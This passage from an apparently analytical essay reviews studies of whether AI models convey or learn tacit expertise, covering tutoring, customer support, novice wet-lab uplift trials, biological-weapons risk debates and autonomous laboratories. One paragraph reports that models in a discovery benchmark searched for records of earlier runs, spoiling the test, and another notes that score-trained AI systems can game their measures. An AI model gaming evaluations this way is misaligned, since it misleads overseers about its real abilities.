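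Most of the gain was in the caring rating, where novices with GPT-4o's guide came 0.82 points closer to the experts than novices with the experts' guide. The overall score is the average of the caring and usefulness ratings, so the difference in usefulness was only about 0.2, which could easily be chance. The first step in GPT-4o's guide was to acknowledge the child's effort, and about 60% of the replies from novices who used it opened with something like "Good try". The experts' guide included encouragement only as one option in a long list. Like the surgeons, the experts had evidently left out something they regularly did, and it was simple enough for novices to copy at once.

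It was also public knowledge. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies using different guides. Replies based on general tips for correcting students, taken from the websites of two American colleges, scored about as well overall as replies based on the guidance from the 320 conversations. They did well on caring but scored 0.4 to 0.6 points lower on usefulness. So the conversations contained something useful about teaching maths, but the experiment with novices does not clearly show that the novices learned it.

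The scoring is another weakness, because GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and marked the replies. Cho and colleagues found similar results when Grok, a model from another company, did the marking. They also had eight experienced tutors rate a sample of 40 replies, and the tutors' ratings had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's of 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness. The scores are therefore less reliable for usefulness, the more important measure. No child saw the novices' replies, so nobody knows whether they would have helped a child learn.

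The paper's title claims more than the comparison can support. The human version came from four tutors, and it reads like a scheme for classifying decisions rather than advice for a beginner. The same experts might have done better if asked for a one-page guide. The novices also saw only one version of each guide, so some of the difference may come from their wording.

### Customer support

A larger study, *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, measured success on the job. It followed about 5,000 customer support workers at a large software company as the company gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies during customer chats. The tool's developers had trained it on past conversations and taught it to favour the kinds of replies the best workers gave.

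Workers with the tool resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30%, while the most skilled and experienced became slightly faster but their quality fell a little. Workers with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't.

We would expect this pattern if the tool passed on the habits of the best workers, who had the least to learn from it. If it had only saved typing, the best workers should have gained as much as everyone else. The weaker workers' messages also became more like those of the stronger workers. For most workers, the company did not assign the tool at random, but Brynjolfsson and his colleagues could compare people who received it at different times.

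When the tool broke down, workers who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it. So they had learned at least some of the skill.

Novices do not always learn more when they can use a model. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review of trials, describes one in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham had a short lesson in Esperanto and then practised. Students who could use ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions and did no better than the others on an exam without it. But *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports learning gains from AI that instructors had designed. The effect may depend on whether someone has set up the model to teach or only to answer questions.

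### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped biology laboratory for eight weeks. It randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI tools, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received training in safety and in using models, but not in laboratory work. They received the goals of five tasks and could try each task as often as they liked.

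Three of the tasks represented the core work of making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to show whether models help people finish. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

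More detailed measures suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Across all five tasks, they estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The clearest advantage was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. Even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance, except among people who attended nearly every session.

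The cell task is also the most informative about tacit knowledge. The organisers had expected it to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, who shows them how to avoid contamination and tell by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the novices managed it without a mentor or a model. They had videos, many attempts and a measurement of each result. This is good evidence that people can recover at least one basic hands-on skill by experiment.

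Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do the work may teach technique better than text does. Between weeks two and eight, people with models came to find them less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

Besides failing to convey manual skill, models often gave wrong answers on another core task to questions that had a definite right answer on paper, and novices had trouble getting correct ones. Participants may also have used the models badly. For example, 40% never showed a model a picture, though one might have helped it identify what had gone wrong. But people who used models more did not do better on the cell task, so more use alone would probably not have been enough.

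### Why written tests give larger effects

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger benefit than any Active Site saw, using eight sets of written and programming problems about biology. Models raised novices' accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper says novices were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

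The samples were small. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, switching between working with and without models. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, typically did one coding task each. Novices with models scored higher than experts on three of the four sets where they could be compared. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had ample time.

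Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. This suggests that the models already had most of the knowledge and that the novices sometimes lowered the scores by ignoring good answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The researchers did not retest the novices without models, so the results show how well a person and a model perform together but not how much the person learned.

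The kind of work probably explains much of the difference from Active Site's results. A novice can copy the answer to a written question from the model. In a laboratory, someone still has to carry out the advice, notice when the result looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get help. Results on one of Zhang's task sets also suggest that models help mainly with finding information. When both groups received the most relevant scientific paper, people with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%. That comparison is weak, though, because some models refused to answer and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

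*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also contrasts large gains in digital analysis with mixed results in laboratories. It adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials with novices underestimate how much models can help people who already have part of the skill.

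### Newer models

Models have improved a great deal since these trials, and the strength of the model mattered in the tutoring study. Cho and colleagues repeated the part in which a model wrote the replies, using other models for guidance. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave broadly the same results as GPT-4o, but guidance from Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did not improve the replies. The researchers did not repeat the experiment with novices.

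Some evidence suggests larger effects in biology. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that non-experts using models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan compared with people using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's finding, from internal studies, that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with the right access. This may be compatible with Active Site's result, because some of Active Site's novices also succeeded, including some without models. The difference between groups therefore matters more than whether some novices succeed.

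Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. One of its organisers, writing for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, argues for repeating such trials about every six months. The trial cost $1.9 million, within the range that developers of biology benchmarks have spent. The organiser thinks finding people who can run such a trial well is harder than paying for it. Until someone repeats the trial, the 5.2% is best read as a measure of how mid-2025 models helped beginners.

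### The dispute over biological weapons

These results matter to governments because many risk assessments are based on the assumption that the need for tacit knowledge protects the public. Instructions for much of modern biology have been available for years, but people without practical skill still cannot carry them out. That protection weakens if models can supply the skill too.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research institute RAND, that tacit knowledge is already a weak barrier. They say the term covers several abilities that are easier to deal with separately, and that people can put each one into words, which a model can then offer to anyone. They held conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance on recreating a virus. They want safety tests to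 measure whether models can guide people through each part of such a project.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is the Norwegian terrorist who built a bomb in 2011 after teaching himself the chemistry from online sources. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, his notes show that he had to make choices and solve unexpected problems as well as follow instructions. The case shows that a determined person can manage without a teacher, but he needed trial and error as well as written instructions. His work was also in chemistry rather than biology, although Brent and McKelvey consider it more complex than much laboratory work with viruses.

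Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, replies that this kind of argument covers only the part of tacit knowledge that people can easily state. She describes three other places where it resides:

- Individuals have personal skills, some of them unconscious, which they pass on by working beside someone for a long time.
- Teams have shared knowledge that no single member holds in full, and most of it disappears when the team breaks up.
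- Organisations have ways of working that help or hinder people in learning from one another.

She adds that novices cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that even correct advice needs adapting to local equipment and conditions.

Her main example is the Soviet anthrax programme. A plant in Kazakhstan received detailed instructions and samples from the Russian institute that had designed the weapon, but its staff could not produce the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work alongside them. Reaching production took five years, much of it spent on experiments to adapt the process to the plant.

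The visit is strong evidence that documents were not enough, as in Collins's laser study. The years of adaptation are evidence that the work also required knowledge the visiting scientists could not have brought, because nobody yet knew how their process would behave in a different plant. People had to measure the local conditions, just as they have to measure the impurities in a bar of silicon.

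Abi Olvera, who writes about AI policy, also compares laboratory biology to an apprenticeship. Her example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained specialists and an estimated $1 billion but failed in an attempt to spread anthrax. A reader who had worked with DNA objected that she exaggerated how delicate most of the work is, and that the cult was unusually incompetent. We can't tell how often such attempts succeed from one failed cult and one successful bomber, because each side can choose the case that suits it.

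Novices in the Active Site trial grew cells without a mentor, which counts against the claim that such skills pass only between people working side by side. But far fewer completed the whole core sequence than grew cells. As with Ryle's chess player, stating each part of a skill does not ensure that a beginner can combine the parts.

The trial also left out much of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers hardest. Participants worked alone and did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project, so the results cannot show how a real group would do. The low completion rates also do not show that the barrier will last, because some failures came from factual mistakes that better models may not make.

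### Which kinds of tacit knowledge the trials tested

Collins's three kinds help explain why the results differ.

| Trial | What the novices did | Kind of knowledge mainly tested |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Wrote replies to children's mistakes | Relational: habits that experts had not mentioned |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Solved customers' problems in writing | Relational, with some collective knowledge of what customers find acceptable |
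| Hong and colleagues | Carried out laboratory tasks | Somatic, mixed with relational knowledge and published facts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answered questions and wrote code | Relational knowledge and published facts |

The best results came with relational knowledge, which Collins thinks people can make explicit. In the tutoring and customer support studies, written records already showed the experts' skill, and the novices had to write something similar. The models in the laboratory trial had no such record of experts' hand movements.

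None of the trials tested much collective knowledge. Knowing how to encourage a child is partly a matter of custom, but one sentence of guidance conveyed most of what the scoring could detect. The shared knowledge of a research team may be much harder to convey.

### A trial that could decide the matter

The laboratory trial compared people who had models with people who did not, but it had no group with a human teacher. Without one, nobody can tell whether the models lacked knowledge or whether text is a poor way to teach the work. A better trial would use a harmless hands-on task with a measurable result, and assign novices at random to five groups. All would have the internet, and four would also have help:

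1. The first group gets no further help.
2. The second can use a current model through text and pictures.
3. The third can exchange text and pictures with a human expert, who never visits the laboratory.
4. The fourth has a model that watches through a camera and corrects mistakes as they happen.
5. The fifth has an expert working beside them.

After several weeks, everyone would repeat the task without help and on different equipment, to show what they had learned themselves.

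If the remote expert's pupils did about as well as those with an expert beside them, words and pictures would be enough to teach that skill, as Brent and McKelvey's argument requires. If the remote expert's pupils did much better than those with the text model, the model would lack knowledge that people can state, and a better model might supply it. If both groups did far worse than the novices with an expert at the bench, the messages would be failing to convey part of the skill. The camera group's results would then show whether a machine can supply that part or whether people have to learn it from another person. If the group with no further help caught up with everyone else, practice alone would be enough.

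The trial would need to be larger than Active Site's. For a result that is either success or failure, the variance σ² in the earlier formula for the number of trials is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average success rate. To detect a rise from 7% to 22%, each group would need about

*n* ≈ 16 × 0.145 × 0.855 / 0.15² ≈ 88 people,

or 440 in all, and more if the researchers wanted to compare every pair of groups with the same confidence. An easier task would make failures more informative, because hardly anyone would learn much from a comparison in which almost everybody fails. The results could also change estimates of risk considerably. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold benefit from models in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people.

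Testing the claim about teams would take a separate experiment. Researchers could give a new, harmless project to established laboratory teams and to teams of equally skilled people who had never worked together, with and without a model that had read the established teams' records. If the new teams did worse without the model but matched the established teams when they had it, much of what a team knows would be in its records. If the new teams lagged even with the model until they had worked together for months, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would be right that some of the knowledge belongs to the team.

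## How well do models learn from experiments?

The trials with novices measured what a model can pass on to a person. A model that learns a skill from its own experiments could use that skill directly, without relying on a novice to understand its advice. Chemists tested simpler versions of this idea years before language models could work in a laboratory.

### Two early contests with chemists

In 2016 a team at Haverford College in Pennsylvania trained a program on a decade of laboratory notebooks, according to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*. The notebooks covered nearly 4,000 attempts to make crystals from vanadium, selenium, oxygen and an organic compound, including many that nobody had published because they failed. The team described each attempt by nearly 300 properties. The program, a support vector machine, looked for the boundary that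 best separated successes from failures. On new combinations of ingredients, the conditions the program recommended produced crystals 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the conditions the chemists chose.

The program therefore halved the failure rate by learning from the kind of record that journals leave out. But chemists had chosen every experiment it learned from, so it also benefited from their judgement about what was worth trying. Its predictions were hard to interpret, so the team used them to build a decision tree, a flowchart that people can read. From the tree, the chemists could state three new hypotheses about which conditions suit which compounds. One involved polarisability, or how easily an electric field shifts the charge in a molecule, which mattered in a way they had not expected from their own experience.

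*Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) compared people with a program that chose its own experiments. The researchers ran a palladium-catalysed reaction under 1,728 combinations of ingredients, temperature and concentration, then turned the results into an online game. Fifty chemists and engineers, from graduate students to professors and industrial specialists, each chose up to 100 experiments, five at a time, and saw the real yields. They could use only those results and what they already knew. The program used Bayesian optimisation, starting from five random choices.

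Every run of the optimiser found the best yield, usually within 50 experiments. Of the 50 chemists, 28 came within 1% of it. That still took skill, since someone picking 100 combinations at random would hit one of the three best only about one time in six. The chemists did better than the optimiser in the first batch, but the optimiser was reliably ahead after the fifth batch, or 25 experiments.

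Many chemists stopped early because they thought they had found the best conditions. To check how much this mattered, Shields and colleagues assumed that everyone who stopped would have reached a 100% yield in the next batch. Even then, the chemists only matched the optimiser. The three best combinations all used an unconventional ligand, a molecule that attaches to the palladium and changes how it behaves. Shields and colleagues suggest that experts may favour ligands they know from related reactions.

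When the optimiser in the game started from the chemists' first choices instead of random ones, its early results were better but its final results were much the same. On this problem, then, a few batches of experiments could replace what the chemists knew. But the optimiser also started with some information about chemistry. It used calculated properties of each molecule to predict similar results for similar molecules, and its designers had tuned it on six other reactions and written the list of options.

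### Five worlds with invented laws

Choosing well from a list is easier than working out why some choices succeed. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) tested whether language models can discover laws they cannot have read about. Rowstron and Chadha, who work at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK research funder, built five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five rules that don't hold on Earth, which they keep secret so that future models can't learn them in training.

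Their system, called Albert, gives one language model several jobs. It starts by making some general observations with between three and six simulated instruments. Then it repeats a cycle:

1. It proposes several hypotheses, each with an experiment to test it.
2. It chooses the most useful one.
3. It runs the experiment and records the result.

When the records grow too long, it condenses them. The cycle ends when the model decides its theory is complete, or after 24 hours.

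| World | Rules found by GPT-5.5 | Rules found by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All five | Two |
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Ecology, physics and genetics | No more than three in each | No more than three in each |

If each world had exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini at most 16. In ecology, physics and genetics, there were some rules that no model found. But GPT-5.5's result in chemistry is good evidence that a model can recover a whole set of unfamiliar laws by experiment. The model that failed to find Newton's law in simulated orbits was at a disadvantage because it could not choose what to observe.

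The scoring was generous in two ways. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. A model with a one-in-three chance of finding every rule in a single run would therefore get a perfect score about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). They also took no points off for false rules, so a model that found three real rules and invented two scored the same as one that found only the three. Anyone relying on the first model's rules would be wrong about two of them without knowing which. The scoring was strict in another way, because partly correct rules earned nothing.

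Rowstron and Chadha compared the models only with one another, not with human scientists in the same worlds, so it is hard to say whether three rules out of five is a poor score. The models' scores had also risen a lot in the six months before the study came out in June 2026. The newest models in it were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, so the scores may already be out of date.

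In early runs, some models looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments. Rowstron and Chadha consider this sensible, since old records are evidence, but it spoiled the test, so they had to seal the runs off from each other.

### Forty ingredients and a limited budget

Much practical skill consists of adjusting things until they work, without looking for a law. In Rowstron and Chadha's other task, models had to design an alloy by setting 40 quantities, each between 0 and 1. Even with only two settings for each, there would be 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Bayesian optimisation usually works well only up to about 20 variables. Each experiment after the first 15 lowered the final score.

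The measurements contained random errors, but the score depended on the alloy's true quality, so trusting a lucky result lowered a model's score. This risk grows with the number of experiments. If 35 alloys were equally good, the one that measured best would on average look about 2.1 standard deviations better than it was, and with 159 alloys, about 2.7. A careful experimenter therefore retests a promising alloy before choosing it.

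Two OpenAI models and two Google models each made 50 attempts in each of four set-ups: with the instruments alone, with the ability to write programs added, with a memory of useful strategies from earlier attempts added, and with both added. The additions helped surprisingly little. When Gemini 3.1 could write programs, it found the best alloys on average, but it used about 159 experiments per attempt. When GPT-5.4 could write programs, it used about 35 and found somewhat worse alloys, and when it also had the memory, it used about 22.

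Which approach is better depends on how long each experiment takes. At one a minute, 159 experiments take less than three hours, and the better alloy is well worth the wait. At one a week, they take three years, while 35 take eight months. The Gemini models also tended to write ambitious programs that ran out of time or memory, so they sometimes misjudged the resources needed for computing as well as for experiments.

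Rowstron and Chadha also built an optimiser for comparison, with help from a coding tool. They argue that if a language model can't approach a simple optimiser's results on such a task, its reasoning adds more expense than value. However, they wrote the optimiser after they had understood the problem and knew which quantities to vary and what to maximise. A scientist often has to work those things out first, and a language model might be more useful there.

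### Cheaper proteins from a robotic laboratory

Real experiments take time and resources that simulations don't. To reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a Boston laboratory where robots do most of the handling. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, the robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. The work took six months, whereas testing one mixture an hour around the clock would have taken about four years.

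Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. People chose the goal, the measure (cost per gram) and the test protein, which is easy to measure because it glows green. They also drew up the first list of ingredients and wrote the robots' instructions. GPT-5 could ask for more ingredients. It suggested over 20, and staff bought the ones they could find.

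Before the researchers showed GPT-5 the paper behind the previous record, it had already proposed several of the ingredients that made that record possible. It reasoned that certain building blocks of RNA were a major expense and looked for ways to make or recycle them. The paper first appeared six days before GPT-5's release, so the model almost certainly hadn't learned this from it. This looks like a partial rederivation from published biochemistry, though the winning mixtures were new.

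It is less clear how much GPT-5 learned from the experiments. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when people gave GPT-5 the paper, internet access, data-analysis tools and more detailed measurements. They had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract. Any of these changes could have caused much of the improvement.

The cost figures raise a similar question. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields:

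previous record: $1,676 / 2.4 ≈ $698

GPT-5's best mixture: about $1,283 / 3.04 ≈ $422

Extract and DNA accounted for more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. The new mixtures used a sixth less extract and about two-fifths less DNA, but those amounts were standard throughout the project, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose them. Savings on all the other ingredients made up $34 of the $276 reduction, and the rest came from using less extract and DNA and from the higher yield. Smith and colleagues took the earlier recipe's yield from the published paper, so differences in how the two laboratories prepared their extracts could also have affected the comparison.

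GPT-5 discovered regularities. In the last round, for example, mixtures with a cheap additive called spermidine yielded nearly twice as much protein as those without it. But GPT-5 had not added spermidine at random, and may have put it mostly in mixtures that were better for other reasons. Smith and colleagues call the model's explanations plausible but say they need further tests. They also tried one of the mixtures on 12 other proteins, and it produced clearly visible amounts of six of them.

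The staff's skill still helped make learning by experiment practical. GPT-5 noted early on that repeats of the same mixture could differ by more than 40%. Staff who knew how liquids behave in the equipment adjusted some of the ingredients by hand so that the robots could measure them out more accurately, and typical variation fell to 17%. By the earlier formula for noisy experiments, each trial was then worth more than five of the old ones.

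The study did not compare GPT-5 with a conventional optimiser using the same robots, so the result shows that a language model can direct a large search successfully, but not that the search needed one.

### Proteins designed to bind

OpenAI's protein designs of November 2026 depended less on learning from experiments. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models used general reasoning and computer code to design proteins, a task that specialised biology models usually do. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to one of five target proteins. A specialised model then supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked the candidates for testing.

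Of 322 candidate proteins designed by GPT-6.2, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, with at least one success for every target. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with the 19% that the developers of RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, originally reported. Allowing for chance, GPT-6.2's true rate was probably between 8% and 15%, which is lower than RFdiffusion's. A fair comparison, however, would need both systems to work on the same targets and use the same method to pick candidates.

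A second laboratory test gave much higher rates. The model redesigned the parts of existing antibodies that bind to their targets, and 66% to 70% of the new versions still bound. This is an easier problem, because the original antibodies already worked.

OpenAI chose the tasks and measured success by binding. The model had a lot of freedom in designing the shapes, but less in deciding which designs reached the laboratory. The proteins were new, though specialised programs could already design proteins of this kind. The two tests involved different problems, so the second was not an attempt to improve on the 287 designs that had failed in the first. The results show how much a model can do before any laboratory feedback, so they are more relevant to whether strong reasoning can replace practice than to how well models learn from experiments. About nine in ten of the small proteins did not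 bind, so laboratory testing was still needed to find the ones that worked.

### A library of laboratory know-how

*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProtoPilot, which turns a goal stated in ordinary language into a program for laboratory robots. Ginkgo's staff supplied practical know-how as problems arose, but ProtoPilot's developers tried to store it in advance. The system has a library of reusable skills for tasks such as replacing a vague instruction with an exact quantity, arranging samples or operating a particular machine. The developers started the library with experts' practical rules, including ways to avoid common failures. The system then writes new skills, tests them and revises them based on errors, expert comments and laboratory results.

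Three laboratory scientists compared plans from seven systems for 34 tasks without knowing which system wrote each plan. They ranked ProtoPilot's plan first 71% of the time (chance would be 14%), although they agreed with one another only moderately. Across 294 tasks, 96.6% of ProtoPilot's robot programs passed automatic checks for errors and equipment compatibility, compared with 64.6% for the next best system.

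A program can pass such checks and still fail in the laboratory, so laboratory results are more informative, though there are fewer of them. ProtoPilot produced 15 of 16 planned variants of two light-producing proteins. A harder task, assembling DNA from short pieces, failed at two stages. The system then revised its plan, and later attempts worked.

Users set ProtoPilot's goals, and its developers built the 294 tasks from 98 established procedures. ProtoPilot mostly reproduced what experts already knew how to do. Some of that knowledge came from the experts' rules and some from trial and error, and success on a task does not show which mattered more. The library also holds only what someone can write as a rule or a program. That includes much of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, but the library would need data from a camera or another measurement to capture a technician's feel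 for when a sample looks wrong.

### When the trials stay slow

All these systems could get results fairly quickly. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, reviewed how much AI might speed up biomedical research, where experiments are slower. They estimated that the AI of the time could make research roughly twice as fast, and that future systems might make thinking tasks up to 100 times faster and physical tasks up to 25 times faster. The eight senior biomedical researchers they consulted doubted that AI could greatly speed up designing and running experiments.

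Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments. With both of the larger estimates, it would go

1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5/25) = 40 times faster.

If the experiments took as long as before, perhaps because cells need time to grow or patients need time to recover, it would go only

1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5) ≈ 2 times faster.

Further gains would then have to come from running more experiments at once or from needing fewer. Needing fewer is harder and closer to expertise, and a count of 36,000 trials does little to measure it.

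### A hidden craft and a count of the trials

None of these studies measured how many experiments a model needs to replace an expert in a craft. Researchers could measure this by hiding a known craft from the model, giving it only the apparatus and a measure of success, and counting the trials it needs. The Russian technique for getting sapphire to ring would suit this test because there is one number to maximise, the work is harmless, and the result depends on details such as the thread, the grease and the length of the suspension.

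Collins has published many of those details, and current models have probably read them. The organisers could use crystals of another material and label the threads and greases only with numbers. Then:

1. An expert works with the apparatus for several months. The organisers record the highest *Q* she achieves and lock away her notes.
2. A model controls a robot that can change any part of the set-up, including some parts that make no difference. It sees the measured *Q* and pictures from a camera.
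3. Ten physicists who are new to such work use identical apparatus, as do ten who have experience with similar crystals. So do a Bayesian optimiser with a list of the settings and a program that chooses at random.
4. The model and the two programs each start afresh ten times, with no access to earlier records. The organisers count the trials until each run or person reaches 90% of the expert's *Q*, and report every result instead of only the best.
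5. The model writes instructions, and another group of newcomers tries to follow them.

Comparing how many trials new and experienced physicists need would show how many trials experience saves. If newcomers typically needed 200 and experienced physicists 20, experience would save 180 trials, or 18 days of work at ten trials a day. In a craft where each trial took three months, 180 trials would take 45 years.

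If the model needed only about 20 trials, it would have matched the experienced physicists without their practice, through reasoning or general judgement learned from text. If it needed 200, it could still recover the craft, but only where it was practical to run that many trials. If the optimiser did as well as the language model, the language model's reasoning would have added little. If only the experienced physicists reached the target, the craft would depend on something that the newcomers and the machines did not get from the measurements or the pictures.

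The organisers should also leave one important cause off the optimiser's list, such as a pump that shakes the crystal whenever it runs. The optimiser could not correct for the pump, but a model might detect from the pictures that bad readings came when the pump was on, much as Pendray noticed which iron gave him good blades.

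## What happens when success can be measured only indirectly?

A physicist trying to make a sapphire crystal ring for longer can measure her success with an instrument, but many experts have no such direct measure. A teacher may never find out whether a pupil's grasp of fractions lasted, and a scientist who chooses one project doesn't see how the rejected ones would have turned out. Good feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, and here it is late, partial or mixed with the effects of other causes. Anyone who wants to learn such a skill, or test whether a machine has it, therefore needs an indirect measure of success.

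### What stands in for success

The most common proxy is another expert's opinion, and experts often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the variation in the scores was subjective and that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted.

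Experts can also write down in advance what a good result must contain. *Into the Unknown* (2026) does this for 15 open scientific problems. An AI agent receives a published paper with its code and data and tries to extend the work. The benchmark turns a scientist's conditions for success into specific questions, which a second AI agent answers about the submission. A separate list of questions covers conduct that would make any result untrustworthy. Such criteria make grading more consistent, but to write them, experts must put their judgment into words. The surgeons who taught an emergency operation left out most of its decisions, and a scientist writing criteria may likewise leave out something she would have noticed at once in a finished paper.

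Citations show whether other researchers used a piece of work, but they take years to accumulate and also reflect fashion and fame. Short-run results arrive sooner. A cancer researcher may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long the patient lives, and an AI researcher may try a training method on a small model before training a large one. These early results can mislead, because a drug may shrink tumours without helping patients live longer, and a method that improves a small model may not improve a large one.

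### Choosing the best of a thousand

A simple example shows how much value can be lost by choosing with a proxy. Suppose someone must pick one of 1,000 options, whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a perfect measure, they would pick the best option, which is worth about 3.24 on average.

Now suppose that each option's score is its true value plus a random error with standard deviation *s*. The scores are more spread out than the true values, so the top score rises to about 3.24 × √(1 + *s*²). But on average only a fraction 1/(1 + *s*²) of any score is real. Multiplying the two gives

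true value of the chosen option ≈ 3.24 / √(1 + *s*²)

| Standard deviation of the error | Score of the chosen option | Its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.45 |

Even the worst of these proxies is far better than choosing at random, which yields 0 on average. But the chosen option's proxy score is much higher than its true value, and the score is higher still when the proxy is worse.

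Considering more options is a laborious remedy. With an error of 1, it would take about 250,000 options to get back to a true value of 3.2. Improving the measurement usually takes less work, since averaging four ratings, each with an error of 2, gives an error of 1. This works only if the raters make independent mistakes, because averaging doesn't remove a prejudice they all share.

The NeurIPS reviews correspond roughly to the middle row, because a score that is half subjective has as much error as signal. This treats the other half as a measure of real quality, which is an optimistic assumption.

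These figures also assume that the errors follow a bell curve. Heavier tails, meaning more frequent extreme errors, can ruin the selection. Suppose 990 of the options have a typical error of 1 and the other ten have a typical error of 10. One of those ten will nearly always rank first, and the chosen option will be worth only about 0.2 on average. Heavier tails in the true values have the opposite effect. If a few research ideas are worth a hundred times as much as the rest, they will stand out despite ordinary errors.

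The example leaves out people's reactions to being measured. A researcher whose career depends on citations can learn to write papers that attract them, and the error then grows where the score is highest. A measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, which is known as Goodhart's law. AI systems trained to maximize a score can have the same problem.

### Research judgement as a stock that wears out

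Research judgement is the hardest common case. Oliver Sourbut, whose three factors determine how much effort learning by experiment takes, treats it as a stock, like a factory's machinery. Researchers and teams build it up by observing experiments, their own or other people's. It declines as people forget and as the field moves on to questions that the old experiments do little to answer.

In the simplest model, a researcher gains an amount *a* of judgement each year and loses a fraction *d* of what she has. Her judgement stops growing when it reaches *a*/*d*, where the yearly loss equals the gain. If a quarter goes out of date each year, she can never hold more than four years' worth, however long her career. To raise that limit, she would have to see more experiments each year or learn more from each one.

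On Sourbut's account, thinking harder is a poor substitute for seeing results. If thinking harder means producing more ideas and picking the best, the returns shrink quickly. Going from 1,000 ideas to a million raises the value of the one picked from 3.2 to 4.9 with a perfect measure, and from 2.3 to 3.4 when the measure has an error of 1. Sourbut grants that real reasoning can do better, because a person can build on an earlier idea instead of starting over each time. His account is an informed opinion, and nobody has measured how fast judgement accumulates or wears out.

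### Tests of whether models can pick good research

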